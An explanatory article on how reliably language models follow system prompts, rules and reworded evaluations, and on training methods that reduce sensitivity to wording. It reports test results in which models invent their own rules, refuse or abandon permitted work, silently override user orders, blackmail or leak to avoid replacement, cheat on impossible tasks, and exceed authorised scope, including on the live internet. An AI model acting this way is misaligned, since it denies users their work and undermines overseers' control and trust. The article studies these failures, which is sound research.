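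None of these companies reports how often its model obeyed the line in question. To measure that, we need tests that compare many models on instructions whose results a program or a judge can check.

### Does the system prompt outrank the user?

Developers generally intend their instructions to take priority over the user's. Nothing in the chat format enforces this, so it has to come from training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the sources of text in a prompt, with the developer's system message at the top, the user's messages below it, and text from third parties, such as web pages and tool results, at the bottom. Using examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions, they then trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if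 it had never seen those that conflicted.

In the newspaper's summarising tool, for example, the system prompt requires British spelling. If a reader asks for 50 words, the model should follow both instructions because they are compatible, but it should keep to British spelling if the reader asks for American.

Researchers can easily test whether such a ranking holds when code can check which instruction a response followed. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of simple requirements that no response could satisfy together, such as writing an email in English and writing it in French. A response could follow the instruction with priority, the other one, or neither.

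Testing only one arrangement of the two instructions isn't enough, because a model may prefer one of them. Suppose a model writes in English 90% of the time, regardless of which instruction is in the system prompt. It appears to follow the developer 90% of the time when the English instruction is there, but only 10% of the time when the French one is. The average is 50%, which is what we would expect if the system prompt had no priority. Geng and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind and concluded that separating system and user messages did not establish a reliable ranking, even for conflicts over formatting. Their paper first appeared in February 2025, so the models they tested are several generations old, and companies have had time since then to do more training on giving system prompts priority.

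*Who is In Charge?*, a workshop paper that followed up this result, looked for the priority inside the network. Its researchers could detect from a model's hidden states that two instructions conflicted, so the model wasn't simply overlooking the conflict. They then tried to strengthen obedience to the system prompt by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering raised compliance with whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, whether it came from the system or the user. Even steering in a random direction raised compliance, so the numbers they had chosen can't have specifically controlled obedience to the system prompt. Numbers that do may still exist, since the experiment tried only a few ways of finding them.

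These conflicts are mild, and nobody in them is trying to get around a rule. Prohibitions on harmful acts also have to work against users who try to evade them.

### Many rules at once

Deployed system prompts contain far more than one instruction. In.gr describes a collection of prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland, persuaded popular chatbots to reveal. They range from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. Claude's forbids reproducing song lyrics, for instance, and ChatGPT's bans stock phrases such as "If you want". (A chatbot can make mistakes in reciting its own prompt, so these texts may not be exact.)

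A model that usually follows each rule in a system prompt will still often break at least one if the prompt has many rules. If it follows each rule 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow every rule in a 50-rule prompt 61% of the time and every rule in a 200-rule prompt 13% of the time.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed various instructions one at a time before combining them. Ten of them that a single response could satisfy together are:

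| Instruction | Success when given alone (%) |
|---|---|
| Include a title | 100 |
| Put the response in quotation marks | 100 |
| Use no commas | 100 |
| Include certain keywords | 98 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 96 |
| Avoid certain keywords | 95 |
| Include placeholders | 95 |
| Use a set number of bullet points | 88 |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 87 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 73 |

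The ten rates average 93%, but their product is only 47%. The same study tested six style rules for code. GPT-4o always added a licence notice, described each function and indented correctly, but it kept to the maximum line length in 87% of programs and to the rule on variable name length in 79%. The product of all six rates is 68%. In both sets, the instructions that required counting lowered the product most.

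The real rate for a combination of rules will be higher than the product of the individual rates if failures cluster in the same difficult requests, as they did in IFEval++. If the rules interfere with each other, so that a model fails to follow a rule it would follow alone, the real rate will be lower.

Rules do interfere with one another when there are many of them. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) told 20 models from seven providers to write a text that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. Including a keyword is one of the easier instructions, and GPT-4o followed it 98% of the time when it was the only one. With 500 keywords, even the best model included only 68% of them. The strongest models' performance was stable up to a certain number of rules and then fell more sharply, a pattern that *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a later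 study of the same question, calls "threshold decay".

If system prompts behave in the same way, a developer who adds one rule at a time may see no harm for months and then a decline that no single rule explains. Testing a prompt with 50 rules would also be a poor guide to how it performs with 200. But the analogy is loose, because every keyword rule applied to every response, whereas most rules in a deployed prompt apply to only a minority of responses. Claude's rule about lyrics, for example, doesn't apply when a user wants help with a spreadsheet. The model may therefore have fewer rules to follow in any one response than the prompt's length suggests, although it still has to work out which ones apply. These studies also used only one prompt format, as *Prompt Design at Scale* points out, so they don't show whether a better layout would move the threshold.

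*The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested ten models in a setting closer to commercial use. The models had to answer business questions from retrieved documents while following a company's instructions. The most compliant model broke an instruction 660 times and the least compliant 1,330 times, while accuracy ranged from 76% to 88%. The choice of model could therefore halve the number of violations, though these counts aren't failure rates, because one response can break several instructions. According to the researchers, good results on general benchmarks did not guarantee compliance.

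### Steps out of order

Some system prompts contain procedures as well as rules. A customer service script might tell the model to ask for an order number and, if the customer has none, to skip to step 9. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) tests whether models can follow such jumps. It uses rephrased questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and changes only the structure of the prompt, so that the same knowledge is required whether the model answers the questions in sequence (the linear version) or has to move between them out of sequence (the jumping version).

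In 10,000 evaluations of six open-weight models, accuracy was up to 72% lower under jumping than in the linear version, and the median was near zero on many runs. Depending on the setting, about 33% to 60% of the failures came from breaking the order rather than from wrong knowledge.

Reicin then tried to fix the problem with more structured prompts, using lists of up to 300 questions. The prompts told the model to plan first, gave it the path through the questions, or had it write out the path itself. They raised the share of required steps the model attempted from about 21% to 90%, but the share it got right rose only from about 2% to 22%. If both shares are out of all the required steps, accuracy on the attempted steps rose from roughly 10% to 24%. A developer who checked only whether every step had an answer would have thought the problem was almost solved.

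Paths that the model wrote itself worked about 17% better than supplied paths in the same format. Reicin suggests that the process of writing the path matters. Position may matter too, since a path the model has just written is closer to its answers than one in the prompt. A support script with a dozen steps should cause far less trouble than this test, which had 300 quiz questions with jumps between them.

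### Long conversations

A system prompt comes at the start of the sequence, and each exchange puts more text between it and the next response. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), the best-known study of long conversations, measures a slightly different difficulty. It split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole request at once. Most of the loss came from greater variation between attempts, and only a little from lower best-case performance.

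Those models had to assemble a request as it arrived, whereas a model with a system prompt has the full instruction from the beginning and has to keep following it. Camassa and Shiller tested something closer to this by inserting turns that contradicted an instruction. Warning the model that the inserted turns weren't its own helped, but the conflict remained.

In a product, one broken rule could lead to more, because the reply that breaks it usually stays in the conversation as an example. One such example was enough to sway some of the models Camassa and Shiller tested. However, the turns they inserted all broke the instruction in the same way, which a model's own occasional mistakes would not. The instructions also came from the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would keep following a system prompt for longer.

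The product's software can produce similar symptoms. While the bug in Claude Code was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The model still had its instructions, but no record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Users would have had trouble telling this from a model losing track of a long conversation.

### Silent changes to what users asked for

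Failures are most troublesome when the response doesn't reveal them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful work orders from business users, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy or updating a company's software interface. A model could write what the user had ordered, with or without a separate list of suggested changes. AlShikh counted a response as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning the change.

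Two models did far worse than the rest. One was Claude Opus 5.5, which silently overrode the order in 62 of the 145 cases (42.8%). The 95% interval is about 35% to 51%, so a few unlucky cases don't explain the result. The 2,175 evaluations work out to one attempt by each of the 15 models on each of the 145 prompts, so the study can compare models but can't show whether Opus 5.5 would override the same order every time.

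It is also hard to separate an override from an ordinary mistake. A model that writes 60 words instead of 50 also departs from its instructions without saying so, but probably not because it put its own judgment above the user's. Mistakes should go in all directions, while overrides should mostly go one way, for example towards softer payment terms than the user asked for. The rate also doesn't carry over directly to system prompts, because the instructions came from users.

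In late November 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotage, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude models tried to undermine his AI research at every stage. Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating company, claimed that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone. The evidence included Claude's replies when users confronted it. Drew Breunig, another founder, objected that such replies prove nothing, because a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even for a decision that was right. Camassa and Shiller's finding that models predict their own behaviour poorly supports his caution.

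Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He said Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during long tasks and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. If he is right, some apparent disobedience comes from instructions that neither the developer nor the user wrote. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from Anthropic's own tests of a model called Mythos 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left work it could have done unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software around the model could reduce early stops, which suggests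 that wording was part of the problem, but the article doesn't report the size of the reduction.

Anthropic admitted to one intervention that it hid from users. For the first two days after it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted requests about building frontier language models. The possible methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's hidden states and adjusting its parameters. Anthropic estimates this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It ended the practice on June 10, and users now see a message when it blocks their requests.

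## Do safety tests and prohibitions survive rewording?

Developers also run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as they intend, for example whether it tells the truth when a lie would be convenient. The result is usually a failure rate, which a company may rely on when deciding whether to release the model. But these evaluations consist of prompts too, so the failure rate may depend on how the researchers phrased them.

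### Rewording alignment evaluations

Few researchers have measured this directly. In a five-day project in mid-2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, tested 14 models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. They used three evaluations, which measured honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and wrote the sycophancy one themselves. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of the prompts, from typos and formatting to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. LLM judges scored the responses.

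The data did not show that more capable models were less affected, or that changes of tone or framing mattered more than typos. The participants had expected both. A variation that raised one model's score often left another's unchanged or lowered it. The main exception was that models became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. The effect was larger in less capable models, though mostly because of the older Llama models. A different answer may also be appropriate when the question is hypothetical, and the participants acknowledge that they picked this result out of many. With 26 variations and three evaluations, about four of the 78 possible comparisons would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance.

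In almost all the models, rewording the prompt changed sycophancy scores more than repeating the original prompt did. The difference was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

The study was small, with only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. It used 20 runs of each original and four of each variation. If a model fails half the time, a rate from four runs has a standard error of 25 points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1 and had little room to move. I take the study as fair evidence that wording can change a sycophancy score, but not as an estimate of how much. Its unclear results for honesty don't show that honesty scores are stable.

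The same problem appears in studies with other aims. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on data mixed in different proportions and measured changes in the values they expressed on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the measurement with five templates. Training still tended to amplify values under several of the templates, but by varying amounts. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers narrowed the range of agreement scores across the mixtures by 0.04 to 0.19 for instruction tuning, and by 0.31 to 0.60 for three other training methods. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Some of the templates may also be different questions, since one is a request for "the answer" and another for the view closer to the model's own.

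The order of the options also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave base models choices such as whether to build a successor that shares its developers' goals or one loyal to the model itself. Some prompts made a model strongly prefer one letter whichever option it stood for, so the researchers averaged results over several prompts and both orders.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the judge's prompt can also change its verdicts, and *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found something similar for judges of tool calls. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with the correct labels 4.8 to 6.5 points less often on one model's calls when it was given a one-sentence instruction instead of a detailed scoring guide. Its agreement varied by at most 0.6 points between temperature settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the single sentence also contained less information than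 the scoring guide, so the drop may not be due to wording alone, and these judges were not assessing safety.

### What a result from one wording can establish

Suppose a developer tests an agent by telling it to tidy a company's files without deleting any. With wording A, the agent deletes a file in 10 of 500 runs (2%). With wording B, which means the same thing, it does so in 50 of 500 (10%). If the developer's limit is 5%, the agent passes with A and fails with B.

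A developer who tried only wording A would still have learned something. The model sometimes deletes files, and its failure rate under A is probably between 1% and 4%. Its rate under the worst wording must be at least as high. But the test doesn't show how often the model would fail in use, which depends on how people phrase the request. If 90% of requests behave like A and the rest like B, the rate is

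0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%,

and if the two are equally common it is 6%. The wording can change rankings here too: a second model that fails 4% of the time under both wordings would look worse than the first with A and better with B.

Running wording A more often only makes the estimate of its 2% rate more precise. If we treat A and B as a random sample of the ways people might ask, their average is 6%, with a standard error of (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 points even with unlimited runs of each. With 20 wordings that varied as much, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

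With only 50 runs of each wording, the difference could be due to chance. The same rates would mean one failure under A and five under B, and six failures would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time even if the wording made no difference.

Paraphrases can also serve as a control in studies of other effects. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes a test of whether models behave differently when told that a request is part of a safety evaluation. The test presents two paraphrases of each task as part of an internal evaluation, as a message from a live user and as a standalone request, keeping the rest of the text the same. If changing this framing alters the responses no more than paraphrasing the task does, there is little reason to conclude that the model treats evaluations differently. In the full protocol, three people check that the paraphrases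 are equivalent, but in the pilot a language model did this.

### How far do prohibitions lower the rate?

The best-known test of explicit prohibitions is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company that was about to replace it and whose plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Without a prohibition, it blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs and, in another scenario, leaked confidential documents in 96%. The researchers then added three lines to the system prompt, telling the model not to spread personal affairs "or use them as leverage", not to disclose confidential information outside the company, and not to jeopardise human safety. Blackmail fell to 37% and leaking to 75%.

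Each rate comes from 100 runs, which gives the two lower ones a margin of error of about 9 points, so both drops are real. The prohibitions removed about three fifths of the blackmail but only about a fifth of the leaks. Anthropic had revised the scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely, so none of these rates describes ordinary use. Anthropic also reports results for only one wording of the prohibitions, so another might have worked better.

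*From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up from 2026, ran the blackmail scenario on 22 models with and without a safety instruction. For eight of them, the percentage of runs with blackmail was:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 85 |
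| DeepSeek Chat | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

The same instruction nearly eliminated blackmail in some models and had little or no effect in others. The two-point rise for DeepSeek Chat is well within chance. The instruction's effect also depended on the act. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut leaks from 54% to 12%, a much larger relative drop than for blackmail. The post describes the instruction only as telling the model not to jeopardise human safety. If that was the full instruction, some models may not have applied it to blackmail or leaks, which it didn't mention.

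In another condition, the model was told that a compliance team would review its actions but was not given a rule. GPT-4.1 still blackmailed in 71% of runs, compared with 9% when the safety instruction stated the rule.

The newest models scored 0% for blackmail, so their results don't show whether a prohibition would have prevented it. The results also may not predict good behavior in a real office, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored 0%, identified the scenario as a test. Anthropic attributes the improvement in its models to training, and reports that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced the rate in its own tests to zero. In a later study, Anthropic described agents that still acted against users' instructions in other ways, such as altering records or hiding a change to code.

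### What newer system cards report

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, including tests with tasks that the model can't complete honestly. The table shows how often two models cheated, in per cent, with and without an instruction not to:

| Task | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
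|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |

The instruction seems to help the newer model more, but the programming figures may be imprecise. All four are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, the standard error of each difference is about 10 percentage points, so either drop could be due to chance. The rise for Opus 4.6 in the other test may also be due to chance.

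OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer, took the drop in specific misbehaviours from high rates to nearly zero as a sign that OpenAI had papered over particular problems.

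The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite result for the two models. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI ran Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in everyday programming and break them in a hard security task, so a general claim that one model respects its scope better needs more than one kind of test.

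### Did the model misunderstand the limit or disregard it?

A model can break a rule because it doesn't recognise that the rule applies, or because it recognises this and breaks the rule anyway. Clearer wording should help in the first case but may do little in the second. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* points out that ambiguous instructions can produce behaviour that looks like misalignment.

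thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes an example from that model's system card that looks like misunderstanding. In a customer-service test, a policy ruled out a modification, and the model found an indirect way to make it. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent the modification by any route. But the longer policy may have worked partly through emphasis. Repeating the original rule in stronger terms, without explaining its purpose, would have tested that.

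Misunderstanding is less likely to explain Claude Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios, because the added lines described the forbidden acts almost exactly. AISI's tests of Astra provide more direct evidence. In some runs the model was told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and it continued anyway. In others it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Arguing that the action was harmless suggests that the model understood the limit but gave it too little weight. The other argument is harder to interpret, since the model may have read "out of scope" as something weaker than a prohibition. AISI also notes that the model may have been influenced by its awareness that it was in a simulation, and might have seen no reason to respect a limit that protected nobody.

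The evidence from AISI's evaluations in July 2026 is less clear, because the runs don't show whether the agents misunderstood their limits or disregarded them. According to an AISI paper that Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, and some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. The prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named some systems as out of scope. But OpenAI explains that it didn't explicitly say how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

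A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it understood a rule it broke. UK AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as taking out-of-scope actions, and reports that all of them attempted it, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the rule permits the action. If the model correctly answers no but still takes the action during the task, it probably understands the rule, although it may fail to apply it in a long task.

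Problems with scope also contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a Reuters report. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that the model went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

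Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. Training a model to keep going could also teach it to treat limits as difficulties to get past. But a model may also fail to ask for permission because it doesn't realise it needs it. The Reuters report gives neither failure rates nor the wording of the limits, so it doesn't show which of these happened or whether clearer instructions would have helped.

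## What makes models less sensitive to wording?

Finding a wording that works solves the problem for only one prompt and one model. To make the model less sensitive, developers can train it further or use more computation on each answer. They can also accept that some wordings will fail and build surrounding software that catches the failures.

### Training on paraphrases

The simplest training method pairs each example with several phrasings of its instruction. One article and its 50-word reference summary would appear under "summarise this in 50 words" and again under "write a 50-word summary of this article". The loss function is the same as in ordinary instruction tuning.

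Sadrieh compared this method with more elaborate ones on four base models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion). Sadrieh trained the models on up to 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, then tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks did not appear in training. Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Wahle and colleagues also used.

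Mixing all the templates in random order raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over models tuned on one template per dataset. According to the thesis's summary, training on paraphrases gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but in its detailed results a consistency penalty did better on the larger Llama model and gradient merging did better on the smallest Qwen model. Training on paraphrases took more steps because each example appeared once per template. Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in early tests, so the extra steps probably don't explain the improvement.

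Tuning on more templates generally helped the two small models, with most of the benefit coming from the first few. Tuning on a single template worked less well than tuning on the full mix, even when Sadrieh chose that template knowing how each one had scored. Different models also shared the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Rewarding consistency directly

Seeing many phrasings doesn't directly reward a model for treating them alike. A consistency penalty does this by comparing the model's output probabilities under two phrasings of an example and adding the difference to the loss:

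loss = −log p(answer | prompt) + λ × JS(p₁, p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the output probabilities under the two phrasings, averaged over the tokens of the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A model could remove the penalty by giving every phrasing the same wrong answer, so the ordinary loss has to remain.

PPCL, the version Sadrieh tested, had the best results of any method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it did worse than ordinary tuning on a single template on both Qwen models. In the Llama models, PPCL made outputs agree more closely on the training tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

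Contrastive alignment works on the hidden states instead of the output. It pulls together the hidden states of two phrasings of one example and pushes apart those of different examples. The loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between two phrasings of the same example, each s⁻ is a similarity to a different example, and τ is a constant, set to 0.05 in this experiment. With two different examples in the comparison, the loss is 1.10 if all three similarities are 0.7, and raising s⁺ to 0.8 lowers it to 0.24. One of the different examples uses the same template as the original, so the model can't succeed by grouping prompts with similar wording.

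This method, called CoIN, changed the hidden states without making the models more reliable. It brought phrasings together at the last token of the answer, where the loss applied, but had little effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins to answer. Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The gap between same-example and different-example similarity rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other, and answers became no more consistent. Bringing the hidden states of paraphrases closer together was not enough to make the answers agree, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that rewording matters because it moves the hidden state.

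### Merging gradients

When phrasings push a parameter in opposite directions, ordinary training averages the pushes and they partly cancel. Sadrieh adapted a technique for combining separately tuned models into a method called Prompt-TIES, which computes one gradient for each phrasing and merges them in three steps:

1. Trim: in each phrasing's gradient, set the smallest 20% of the values to zero, ignoring their signs.
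2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Merge: for each parameter, average only the values that have the elected sign.

Suppose that a model has five parameters and that an example has three phrasings. Trimming removes one value from each phrasing's gradient:

| Parameter | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Ordinary average | Prompt-TIES |
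|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | −2 (trimmed) | 2 | 4 |
| C | −4 | 2 | −5 | −2.3 | −4.5 |
| D | 3 | −1 (trimmed) | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| E | 1 (trimmed) | −5 | −3 | −2.3 | −4 |

The phrasings agree on parameter A, so merging changes nothing there. On each of the other parameters, one phrasing disagrees, and the merged update follows the majority at full strength. A related method, Prompt-DARE, drops random values instead of the smallest ones and had similar results.

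Sadrieh measured how much the score on each item varied between templates, then averaged this across items. He left out items that the model failed under every template, because they would count as perfectly stable. This average variation fell by nearly half in the two small models. If every answer were either right or wrong and all items were alike, a fall from 0.12 to 0.06 would mean that the model went from failing under about one wording in seven to about one in 16. The small Llama model lost some accuracy, but the small Qwen model did not.

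A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the small Llama model, tuned on paraphrases, had been especially unstable. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Even this change counts as an improvement on the variance measure, because the average excludes questions that the model never gets right. Gradient merging also did little to improve the worst template's average score. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

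Sadrieh attributes the lack of benefit in the two larger models to LoRA, which trains only added weights, arguing that the resulting weight changes are harder to combine. That may be right, but the small models had full tuning and the large ones had LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The larger models also varied less to begin with. Their best methods brought the variance below 0.03, compared with 0.06 in the small models. That difference is bigger than most of the differences between training methods.

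Gradient merging also takes more memory because the software has to hold a separate gradient for each phrasing. Five phrasings require five times as many gradient values as usual, although the software can split them across several processors.

### Training on related requirements

Sadrieh used mostly classification and short-answer tasks, which have few requirements on the form of the response. The best comparison for such requirements comes from Dong and colleagues, who tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for 312 steps on each of two datasets. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The other contained new cousin prompts based on IFEval. Llama 3.3 wrote the responses, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check.

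Tuning on cousin prompts raised the share of groups in which the model passed all ten prompts from about 35% to more than 45%. Tuning on Alpaca slightly lowered that share. Dong and colleagues conclude that closely related examples improve reliability more than a large amount of general data does.

However, the training and test prompts came from the same IFEval prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. A training prompt could therefore differ from a test prompt by a word or two, and the model may have become more reliable mainly on those tasks. The datasets also differ in both their resemblance to the test and their responses, since only the cousin prompts came with responses selected for meeting the constraints. Tuning on cousins of one set of prompts and testing on cousins of another would show how far the benefit extends.

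Reinforcement learning with checkable constraints is another way to train on many wordings. The code that checks a 50-word limit stays the same when the prompt is reworded, so developers can use it to reward short enough summaries under every paraphrase they produce. Unlike a consistency penalty, this method doesn't reward a model for failing the same way under every wording.

But a model can overfit to the constraints it is trained on. Dong and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Pyatkin and colleagues that collected 300 instructions with 58 kinds of constraint not found in IFEval, and found that models' ability to follow constraints had only limited generalisation to new kinds. A model that has learned to avoid commas and count paragraphs may therefore still struggle with a requirement it wasn't trained on. This weakness differs from prompt sensitivity because the requirement itself is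 new, so more paraphrases of the old requirements wouldn't necessarily fix it.

### More reasoning

Developers who can't retrain a model can give it more time to reason. Dong and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models, and measured how often each passed all ten cousin prompts. More effort usually helped, most of all for GPT-5-mini, but it made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 less reliable. In some of the reasoning the researchers read, the model inferred what the user wanted and adapted its response. Reasoning isn't necessary for high reliability, though, since Llama 3.3, the most reliable open-weight model in the study, doesn't use it.

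Step-by-step reasoning helped much less against damaged text. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer the six multiple-choice benchmarks in Brittlebench with and without it. They damaged the text with typos, missing function words and extra spaces, three changes that had been especially harmful. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 answers for every one it spoiled, so it clearly raised accuracy. But the loss from the damaged text shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The paper describes this as a 17% reduction, although 0.41 points is about 15% of 2.79. Each condition was run only once, so some of this small improvement may be due to chance.

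A possible reason is that errors in the question also affect the reasoning. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of the reasoning, and the ratings fell when the questions contained errors. The two experiments also used different tasks. A model can draft a summary, count its words and revise it before answering, but when a question is garbled, the model has to start reasoning from the garbled text.

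### Keeping a response that passes a check

Software can also request several responses and keep one that meets the requirements. For our summary, it would count the words in each response and return one with no more than 50. If each response passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent responses passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that each try succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that all ten cousin prompts succeed is

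with one try each: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

with up to three tries each: (1 − 0.1³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Retrying can add little computation if the software stops at the first response that passes. With a limit of three tries and a 90% success rate, it generates an average of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 responses per prompt. At a 20% success rate, the average is 2.44, and the user waits longer.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of drawing several random responses to each prompt in IFEval++. With three responses per prompt, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did with one response. Scores kept rising up to about 12 responses, then levelled off.

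Three tries would nearly have been enough if every try had the same independent chance of success, but some prompts are much harder than others. If the model succeeds on a prompt 20% of the time, it has a 49% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 93% chance in 12. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, its chance in 12 tries is just 11%. The failures that remain after a dozen tries probably come mostly from prompts on which the model almost never succeeds, and clearer wording or a better model should help more with those than more tries would.

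These results are a best case because Dong and colleagues used the benchmark's own code to decide whether any response passed. The selector could therefore never choose a response that the benchmark would reject. A product would first have to extract the requirements from the user's request. The researchers suggest that a language model could do this and write code to check the responses, but that model may also be sensitive to the wording of the request.

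An unreliable checker limits what more tries can achieve. Suppose that it accepts every good response but also accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of accepted responses that are good is then

p / ( p + (1 − p) f ).

With f = 0.2, this is 98% when the model succeeds on 90% of tries, but only 56% when it succeeds on 20%. More tries make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't raise these percentages. Requirements that code can't check would need an LLM judge, whose verdicts can also depend on wording.

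Predicting which wording will work before generating anything would take less compute. Dong and colleagues tested three predictors on two models: the model's stated confidence, the perplexity of the prompt, and the hidden-state classifier mentioned earlier. Given one prompt that the model followed and one that it didn't, the classifier gave the successful prompt a better score about 76% of the time. Stated confidence and perplexity were right 50% to 55% of the time, little better than chance. The classifier might help to choose between wordings, but it would still miss many failures.

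### Calibration and averaging

Calibration is meant to remove a template's general bias towards one answer. It applies when a model chooses from a fixed set of answers and the software can read their probabilities. In contextual calibration, as Sadrieh describes it, the software first puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" into the template. Since there is no question to answer, any preference the model shows must come from the template or from the model's own tendencies. The software then adjusts the probabilities for real inputs to remove this preference.

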